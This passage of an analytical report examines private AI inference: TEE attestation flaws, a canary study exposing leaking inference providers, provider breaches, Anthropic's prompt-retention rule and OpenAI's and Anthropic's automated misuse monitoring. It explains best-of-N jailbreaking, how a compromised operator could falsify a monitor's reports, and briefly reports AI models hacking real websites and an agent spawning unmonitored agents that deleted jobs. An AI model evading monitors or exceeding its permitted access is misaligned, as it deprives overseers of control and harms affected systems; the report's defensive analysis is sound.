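Companies that sell TEE services played this down. Phala (2025) told its cloud customers that they "remain fully protected", although it conceded in the same statement that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs. Secret Labs, which runs protected virtual machines, called physical access "effectively impossible" in a certified data centre and pointed out that an outsider would also have to redirect users' traffic to a fraudulent server. Those are fair points about outsiders, but customers buy confidential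 computing largely to protect themselves from the people who run the machines. Those people, or the data centre they rent from, can open the server.

If a machine's location matters, somebody has to vouch for it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP contains no real endorsement from Google as the operator, so it doesn't establish that a machine is in a Google data centre. Secret Labs, Phala, NEAR AI and several other companies responded to the attacks with Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a known cloud operator. This makes it harder to pass off a computer in somebody's garage as a cloud server, but the user has to trust the witnesses and the data centre's staff, and the hardware was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

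Flaws that need no physical access also continue to appear, but vendors can usually patch them. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let a malicious host interfere with virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP, and AMD issued patches. An open-source library for checking Intel attestations, dcap-qvl, also received a fix that month. Earlier versions didn't verify a signature properly, so an attacker could make a malicious enclave look genuine. Clients can use attestation to refuse machines with old firmware, as the journal application described earlier does, which gives some protection against processor flaws but none against mistakes in the client's own checking software.

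*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares trusted execution environments (TEEs) with end-to-end encrypted messaging, where the guarantee that the company can't read messages is mathematical. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

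### Two million prompts with bait in them

Most customers of AI services have no attestation to check. OpenRouter gives customers a single interface to many inference providers. According to Miller's figures, it processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, and TEE-based providers handle 0.5% or less of them. The other providers offer a policy instead of an attestation. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, investigated whether those policies could be relied on.

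*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, a kind of bait known in security as a canary. Only the team had a reason to use the links or keys, so if anyone else did, someone had read the prompt.

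*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, starting in mid-July with the first, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied requests from the providers' real customers. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag, which Moore wrote "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

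Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In one marketplace, requests go to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection".

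The same article describes a notice in which MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had found no sign of prompts or answers otherwise reaching third parties, and it disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. The security system had broken a privacy promise, and customers had no way to see that the system existed.

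Unlike attestation, the canary test requires no cooperation from the provider and no trust in the hardware. But it catches only people who use what they steal. An insider who only read the prompts would never set it off, so the count of three breaches is a minimum.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that, in response to the findings, the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). The company took some of these measures only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method for regular use and will require validation before restoring ZDR status to any endpoint.

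OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December. Miller lists Phala, which serves models only from TEEs, as apparently among them. OpenRouter's public figures are consistent with this, since it had been sending Phala roughly 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and that traffic stopped after 11 November. Miller says TEE providers are overrepresented among the three, given their tiny share of traffic. One company is too few to conclude much from, and the most likely lesson is that a small firm can have excellent hardware and still have ordinary security problems.

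### Phala and NEAR AI

Miller writes that a TEE should have stopped the theft that Moore's study uncovered, but Phala's breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, a test setting without the TEE's protection. The attack also required a way in through a system outside the TEE, Phala's monitoring dashboard.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, with production traffic passing through Phala software left in bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?* had found on 5 May 2026 that every Phala model it listed started from a development image, a version of the system software meant for programmers, which let the operator log in to the machine. The chip measured the script that allowed this, so the attestation was accurate, and a reader who looked up the script could see that the operator could log in. But a client that only checked for a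 valid signature from a genuine chip would have accepted the machine.

Customers who came through OpenRouter were even less able to make a useful check. According to Dragos, when a request goes through an aggregator, every company along the route can normally read the whole prompt and the answer. A TEE at the last company doesn't prevent the earlier ones from reading them.

Phala had suffered another breach on 31 May and 1 June 2026. An attacker exploited a flaw in its cloud interface to replace the startup scripts on other customers' protected machines and copy their secrets. Phala reports that the attestation chain was unaffected and that the attack exposed only machines whose keys came from its "offchain" key service, not those that used the "onchain" service, which releases keys according to rules on a public blockchain. This is modest evidence that public records can prevent some attacks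 as well as document them.

NEAR AI was using the TEE, but the software inside it was flawed. Miller traces the attack to SGLang, an open-source program that NEAR AI uses to serve models. One of SGLang's administrative functions could run code, and NEAR AI had not set the password meant to protect such functions. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy (the program that receives requests and passes them on), let an outsider reach that function. The attacker used it to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

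NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations or files from its discontinued chat product. It has fixed the vulnerability and replaced the affected credentials.

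Attestation offered little protection here. NEAR AI's machine had started with the expected software, which already contained the flaw, and code that an intruder adds later does not normally change the fingerprint. The dstack audit would not have caught the flaw either, because SGLang and NEAR AI's proxy were outside its scope.

### What the volunteers caught and missed

Volunteers do much of the review of these services, using published code and attestation evidence. Miller says the usual approach is to look for a way the host could change what software runs, or what that software can access, without the attestation showing it.

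Teemoon, a small company whose Android app connects to NEAR AI, has published one of the most thorough sets of reviews, covering every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside requests to those functions. By teemoon's own account, they missed both steps of the attack, which used a flaw in the proxy to reach a control function that could run code.

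Reviewers did worse with Venice, which resells private inference. A researcher who writes as KTibow reported in November that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could read the answers to supposedly end-to-end encrypted requests, because the key that protects the answer travels outside the encryption and Venice's server handles it. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed this. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, a Slovak hackerspace founder, did two. The flaw may have been easy to miss because it was on the way to the protected machine, and a reviewer who concentrates on the attestation is looking at the machine itself.

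In both cases the evidence was public for months, so outsiders could look for the flaws without the provider's help. But publication didn't oblige anyone to act. NEAR AI's functions still had no password in November, two months after teemoon described how weakly they were protected.

### When an overseer relies on the same hardware

A user relies on attestation to know that nobody else is reading their data. An overseer may rely on it to know that a misuse checker is running inside the TEE and that its reports are genuine. An auditor may need it to know which model a test ran on. If the TEE is compromised, none of them can trust the attestation.

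An intruder who can run code where a server handles prompts, as at NEAR AI, can read what users send. If a misuse checker ran in the same place, the intruder might also be able to block or falsify its reports. A dishonest operator with a stolen attestation key could present a valid attestation for a checker that was not running.

The overseer would probably take longer to find out than Moore's team, which learned of the thefts because the thieves used the stolen keys. An overseer who receives no alarms can't easily tell whether the checker was disabled or there was no misuse. Sending a test request that should raise an alarm would help, but an alarm would show only that the checker worked for that request.

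The chip makers' position on physical attacks also suits users better than overseers. A hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud company can reasonably expect the company's staff not to attach devices to the memory, because discovery would cost the company far more than the patient notes are worth. An AI developer under oversight, however, may own the building and have plenty of time and a strong motive to cheat, and it can easily afford the attack equipment, which costs less than $1,000.

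The reply is that the alternative is usually a promise, which gives outsiders nothing to inspect. Miller describes TEEs as a way for providers to back up their ZDR policy with evidence of compliance that a client can check before sending anything and an auditor can check afterwards. The cases from 2026 mostly support this. Outsiders saw Phala's development images half a year before the November breach, and they saw the missing password at NEAR AI. By contrast, nobody outside MiniMax could have found its link-opening monitor by reading published code. Overseers benefit too, because they can see what a published checker checks for and whether the developer has quietly weakened it.

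Attestation helps guard against carelessness and against an operator who cheats by changing the software. It is much weaker against an owner who has extracted a key from the hardware, because that owner can forge an attestation that looks like any other, and a public log would record it as genuine. An overseer who has to consider such an owner needs some evidence that doesn't come from the chip, such as an inspection of the machines.

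## Why providers want to keep records of use

Even a seal that works perfectly costs the provider something, because the provider loses its record of what people did with the model. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it could not do without that record for its most capable models. It began to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even from business customers who had zero-retention agreements. The reasoning applies to any service that deletes or seals its customers' data, and it has four premises:

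1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests.
2. To see it, somebody has to keep the content of the requests, or something derived from the content, for a time.
3. Someone other than the user has to be able to act on what the record shows.
4. Zero data retention (ZDR) and sealed inference remove the record.

If all four premises are true, a provider that offers this kind of confidentiality cannot catch this kind of misuse. Few people would dispute that someone other than the user has to act, since a spy is unlikely to report their own operation. That could be someone other than the provider, such as the owner of a stolen account, who has every reason to stop the thief. The other three premises depend on evidence, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome.

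### Misuse that a single request does not show

According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

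Best-of-N jailbreaking is a cruder case. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99% of the variations and each try is independent, the chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The attacker therefore gets through about 95% of the time, even though the filter looks excellent when tested on single requests. A provider that looks at the tries together sees a long run of refusals from one account, all for nearly the same prompt.

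Real campaigns also stretch over many requests. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to extort targets in several countries over stolen data. That November the company disclosed a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker it investigated had taken up the same way of working. Several of them used stolen API keys, the passwords that a customer's software uses to reach the model. Four of the cases show what the company was able to piece together:

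| Operators | What they did | What spread it over many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Automated workflows rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products recognised it |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies | A lead agent divided the work among many others, and notes carried over from one session to the next |
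| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Stole data from companies and, through one software provider, from about 200 of its customers | The attackers ran further attacks on a victim's stolen key for about three weeks |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Attacked European parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | A month of work on stolen keys, with traffic that blended into the owners' own |

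These cases show that campaigns are long and scattered, but not that a check on single requests would have missed them, because a request to disguise malware looks suspicious by itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has more direct evidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owns it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

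"Several" is vague. Still, OpenAI agrees that the problem exists, even though it was promoting zero retention when Houze spoke and so had a commercial reason to play the problem down. A provider also cannot judge an attacker by the skill shown in one request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations and reports patterns that challenge the habit of rating attackers by technical sophistication.

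The first premise therefore looks sound for cyberattacks, but it rests more on judgement for biological weapons. Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with such a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, which a record would reveal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) answers that a would-be attacker may be stuck at only one or two points, so a single exchange could make a substantial difference. If so, the most dangerous request might not be part of any pattern, and filtering each request as it arrives would matter more than keeping records.

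### How much to keep, and for how long

A provider can detect some patterns from very little data. It could catch the best-of-N attacker by counting each account's refused requests, without storing any prompts. This count would miss Houze's example, because neither question is likely to trigger a refusal. To catch it, the provider could store a topic label for each request and raise an alarm when certain labels appear together. This works for patterns someone anticipated, provided the labels are accurate.

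From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to apply the filters that block dangerous biology requests to any traffic from its human feedback vendors, outside firms whose workers help it improve its models. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. It ran a newer model over them, which flagged 62 transcripts outside of deliberate safety testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in those.

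The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is probably the best argument for keeping content and not only labels. Labels record only what the filter detected at the time, so providers need the transcripts to check again with a better filter.

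The same case makes a 30-day retention period look rather arbitrary. Had Anthropic deleted the transcripts after 30 days, a review in April 2026 could have covered only about the last of the eleven months. Thirty days better suits the campaigns on stolen keys, which lasted three weeks and a month. Other attacks end long before anyone reviews an archive. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Records can stop such an attack only if software reads them continuously. Otherwise they help to identify the attacker and warn the victim afterwards.

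Records are also useless unless somebody looks at them. Thezvi points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic's routine monitoring missed the problem, and the company found it only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review the stored runs.

So the second premise holds in its weaker form, that someone has to keep some records. How much they must keep depends on whether the overseer is looking for a known pattern or wants to be able to find an unknown one.

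### What confidentiality takes away

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can still check each request as it passes through. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers with ZDR. The provider could even keep a count of refusals, depending on what it promised to delete. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask about this, because "zero" may cover prompts and outputs but not logs, metadata and safety signals.

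A program running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could keep an encrypted history for each account and send a warning when it detects a suspicious pattern, if its developer wrote it to do so. A service that computes on encrypted data cannot do this without help from someone who holds a key.

Without a record, nobody can establish what happened. In a small case at Anthropic, an employee's AI agent started other agents, unmonitored, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

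The fourth premise is too strong as a general claim. ZDR and sealing remove the provider's readable copy, but the customer can still keep one, and software can still read a copy that no employee can open. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both rely on such copies. But neither was ready in June 2026, and a provider that offered plain ZDR then had no way to review past use.

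### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos only to approved partners. On 9 June 2026 it began keeping prompts and outputs from both for 30 days, on its own service and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Little changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated and that they could not opt out.

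Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. Its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, said the data would help it defend against new kinds of attack, including those that operate across many requests, and find and reduce cases where its filters wrongly block harmless requests. The original help page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company.

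Other customers were less pleased. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. It still offered the model to its customers as an optional preview, but warned them that when a model requires retention, the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored, and that the data may leave the customer's region.

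The rule also hindered one form of outside scrutiny. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected mostly over who is allowed to see what. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some strictly regulated material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company hold such data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, permits storage of personal data for a definite purpose on a lawful basis, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too sweeping. But a hospital would have to show that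 it had a lawful basis and that the purpose, which Anthropic chose, was definite.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." Days later, OpenAI announced that it would offer businesses its most capable models with zero data retention (ZDR) and look for misuse by other means. A day after that, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure.

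Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's page offers the option only for Fable, although Willing's headline suggests that the company dropped the requirement for Mythos as well. For everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default, including on Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

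The word "essential" in mid-August is hard to reconcile with an exemption two weeks later. Anthropic can fairly reply that it knows these customers, that they are allowed to use the exemption only for internal work, and that the real-time filters stay on. Bank employees are also unlikely to be planning an extortion campaign.

The problem with this reply is that keys can be stolen. Anthropic gives credential theft as a reason for monitoring business customers, and a thief who uses an exempt customer's key presumably gets zero retention too. The exemption therefore leaves Anthropic unable to review past use in a case it gave as a reason for monitoring. Perhaps the company judged that the risk was small for a few months. Commercial pressure probably also contributed to the decision.

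### What critics of retention get right

Thieves can steal whatever a provider stores, so an archive would have made the break-ins that Moore's team uncovered worse. An intruder who spends an hour inside a service that keeps nothing gets an hour of traffic, while one who reaches a 30-day archive may get a month of it. With a programming agent, that could include much of a company's code. Anthropic replies that by default none of its staff can read the data and that it logs every access by its reviewers. Those controls protect better against curious employees than against an intruder who gets around them.

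Courts can also demand stored data. Dataconomy reports that the order to preserve OpenAI's chats applied to users of its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not to enterprise customers or those with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic notes that the government requests it receives may cover content. Its 30-day retention limit reduces the amount of data that can be demanded, but the limit doesn't apply to data the company must keep by law, so a court order could stop the deletion.

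A provider might also misuse the data, or gradually find more reasons to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises concerns that neither company has published its criteria for calling something unsafe, and that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic's wording has already changed slightly. In June it said it would keep data past 30 days in rare cases, as part of a safety investigation. Its current page on retention practices makes the exception for anything its automated systems have flagged, which is a lower threshold than an investigation.

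Automated systems and reviewers make many mistakes. From January to June 2026, Anthropic counted about 398,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. Those figures cover all bans, and few probably involved businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). A customer has reason to worry about what a mistaken flag could expose, but a provider with no record would find it harder to correct the mistake.

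The rule is meant to catch offenders, but a determined one can avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to ai.rud.is, one such model, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, retention mostly collects data from honest customers and careless criminals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the rule to deter some privacy-conscious users, and Anthropic cannot see the traffic of those who switch to another provider.

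Criminals' behaviour suggests that hosted models still offer them advantages over open ones. Anthropic describes a market in stolen keys, with brokers and fraudulent resellers, which would hardly exist if free downloadable models worked as well. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. A stolen key also provides free computing power and hides the thief behind the owner's name. So some serious offenders keep using hosted models, where providers can see their use, at least while the best closed models are ahead of open ones.

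The hardest objection to answer is that no public figure shows how much harm retention prevents. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but that count does not show what those users would have gone on to do, or how many of them a real-time filter would have caught anyway. The September threat report does not show that the 30-day rule works either, because the attackers it describes used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The only misuse it reports of Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. The cases therefore show that ordinary records help investigations, but they do not show whether forcing retention on the last customers without it would add much.

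Defenders of the rule can reasonably argue that a prevented attack leaves no victim to count, and that waiting for proof would mean waiting for a disaster. But Anthropic could publish more than it has without naming anyone. It knows how many attacks it found only by examining multiple requests together, how long each had been running, and how many involved a key stolen from a customer that once had zero data retention (ZDR). With those numbers, an outsider could start to judge whether the rule's benefits justify keeping everyone's prompts for a month.

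## Automated monitoring that provider staff cannot read

The third premise of the case for keeping records was that someone other than the user must be able to act on them. A provider can meet this condition by letting its staff read flagged conversations. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a design for business customers that leaves the reading to software. The software searches prompts and outputs for patterns of misuse and sends a safety signal, a short automated report that describes a suspected problem without including the text behind it.

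The designs differ mainly in who receives the signal. OpenAI gets a brief version and its customer gets a full one, while Anthropic's design sends the signal to the customer. The difference matters a great deal when the customer is misusing the model, but little when a thief is using the customer's account.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide, supplies much of the detail. For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), a request goes through these steps:

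1. The customer sends a prompt and the model answers. OpenAI's servers handle both as plaintext.
2. A safety classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, checks the exchange. If the classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling policy happens to pick it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
3. The system writes this encrypted record to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, with a 30-day expiry. The customer may not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
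4. OpenAI's automated systems look at related exchanges together.
5. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may choose to show OpenAI the text.

If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. OpenAI said in its newsletter that its systems discard the data after analysis and retain only the signals. That is compatible with a 30-day record because the customer holds it. But Convective points out that a compliance team that reads "zero retention" probably doesn't expect to find a month of encrypted conversations in its own storage.

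The second step limits what the system can detect, because it determines which exchanges enter the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sampling policy picks one exchange in 100. An attacker who sends 5,000 harmless-looking requests would leave about 50 of them in storage, which may be enough to show a pattern. But Aleah Houze's example of cross-session misuse involved only a couple of innocent-looking questions, and sampling would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking both of two such questions. The classifier would have to refer them instead, which requires a fairly low threshold for referral, and the customer would then store many more harmless conversations.

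PSP also has a version in which OpenAI stores the data, which its API documentation calls Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"). Flagged content and a sample of requests go into encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. The August announcement promised that customers would control the keys to this kind of storage. A third arrangement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, and apply one of these arrangements instead.

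### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 to replace its 30-day retention rule for eligible businesses. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the beta, which stores prompts and outputs in the customer's own account with Amazon or Google. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data is there. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it, and pays for the storage. On the provider's side, only automated monitoring systems may read the content, and nobody may train models or classifiers on it.

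These systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from the storage or feed it into the system that gathers its other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, but the team can look up the conversations in its own records.

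According to Anthropic's announcement, these flags go "directly to the customer", whose staff then decide what to do. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy. However, Anthropic's real-time filters still check every request, and under its zero-retention agreements the company keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. It can therefore see that an account keeps triggering the filters, even if it can't see why.

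On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment, so Anthropic has a less direct view of any misuse there.

The September design let customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A customer who chose only its own storage would presumably still have let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. One group of banks quoted in the announcement says it helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", so human review may be permitted in some cases.

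### How the two compare

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content is stored | Flagged and sampled exchanges in the customer's storage for 30 days, or on OpenAI's infrastructure under Private Retention | Prompts and outputs in the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI cannot decrypt alone | The customer |
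| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their own platforms |
| What signal leaves | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer, without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff with the text, OpenAI's staff without it | The customer's staff |
| Who can act | OpenAI and the customer | The customer; Anthropic through its filters on single requests |
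| Protection from provider staff | Access rules and customer-managed keys; the announcement mentions no TEE | Access rules and customer-managed keys; the announcement mentions no TEE |
| Status in December 2026 | Phased rollout to API customers since 22 September | Public beta since late November; Microsoft Foundry still to come |

Both designs are for approved organisations. The Next Web notes that PSP does not reach consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

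In the row on protection from staff, "your own keys" means that the customer controls the encryption key, but the provider's software still decrypts the text. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes the usual arrangement. The key stays in the customer's account with a cloud company, Anthropic's systems request access to it, and the cloud company logs each use. The customer can see those logs and withdraw the key. Once the text is decrypted, though, only the provider's own rules and access controls keep an employee from looking at it. A TEE would add a barrier at this point.

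When OpenAI's preview appeared, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026, a Chinese trade report). That description was accurate for about a week. Under EFS, the customer holds both the case and the alert, so Anthropic, which used to keep more than OpenAI, now receives less.

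### A thousand false alarms

Any system that searches for rare events produces mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests, and 10 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- True flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are true: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

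A reviewer who can read the text could separate the true flags from the false ones. At five minutes per flag, this would take about 84 hours, which is tedious but possible. If the reviewer sees only "cyber, high severity", true and false flags look identical and cannot be separated.

Severity ratings help somewhat. Suppose the classifier rates 8 of the true flags and 50 of the false ones as severe. If the provider suspended every account with a severe flag, it would stop 8 harmful requests and punish customers for 50 harmless ones, so it would be right about one time in seven.

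Counting flags per account helps much more. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts, each sending 100. If false flags fall at random, only one or two innocent accounts will collect three or more. An attacker who sends all ten harmful requests from one account will collect nine or ten, so the provider can spot that account without reading any of its requests.

False positives are concentrated among customers whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A firm that tests its clients' network defences routinely asks about break-ins, and a vaccine laboratory asks about viruses. Their alerts would accumulate like an attacker's, in the same categories and probably with the same severities. To tell these customers from attackers, someone has to know what the customer does or read what it wrote.

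The provider can also have a second, slower model reread the stored text before any alert goes out. If this model keeps 95% of the true flags and discards 99% of the false ones, about 9 true and 10 false flags remain, so roughly half of the alerts would be correct. The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to misclassify the same kinds of text. Still, the possible gain in accuracy is a reason for a provider to store content that no employee will read.

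Even then, someone who acts on the category alone would be wrong half the time. That accuracy may be enough to ask a customer for an explanation, but it is poor grounds for closing an account that a hospital depends on.

### When the customer is the offender

The designs differ most in this case. Under PSP, OpenAI learns that a customer's account shows, say, severe cyber misuse, and can restrict or close the account without the customer's consent. It would base that decision on a category and a severity, with the error rates just described.

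The customer also controls the evidence, because it could delete the stored records or withdraw its key. OpenAI's index would then point to records that OpenAI could no longer read. That would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't reveal what the records contained.

As a stronger measure, OpenAI can apply Safety Retention to a customer if that is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Its staff can then read flagged content. A year before PSP, Altman (2025) described a similar arrangement in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*: data would be private even from OpenAI's employees, but the gravest risks might go to human review. Safety Retention is weakened by the requirement to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which tells a guilty customer when to stop or move to another provider. It also doesn't recover earlier requests.

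Under EFS, the Safety Case goes to the offender's own organisation. This usually works in a large bank, where the offender would be one employee among thousands and the security team would have good reason to act. But in a small company that exists to commit fraud, the security team and the fraudsters may be the same people, and the alert would only tell them that they had been detected.

The premise that someone other than the user can act therefore holds only if the customer and the user are different people. Anthropic's remaining protections are its choice of eligible customers, its filters on single requests and the classifier results it retains. Choosing customers carefully probably provides most of the protection. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 large organisations, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and such customers are unlikely to be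 criminal enterprises. The design would be riskier if Anthropic offered it to companies it knows less well.

This is a real advantage of OpenAI's scheme. A provider that receives even a crude signal can do something about a bad customer.

### Stolen keys and misbehaving agents

When a thief uses a customer's key, the customer is the victim and wants to know. In both designs, the customer's security team receives an alert and can read the conversations, so the base-rate problem largely disappears. The team also has information that no provider has, such as whether the employee who holds the key was on holiday at the time.

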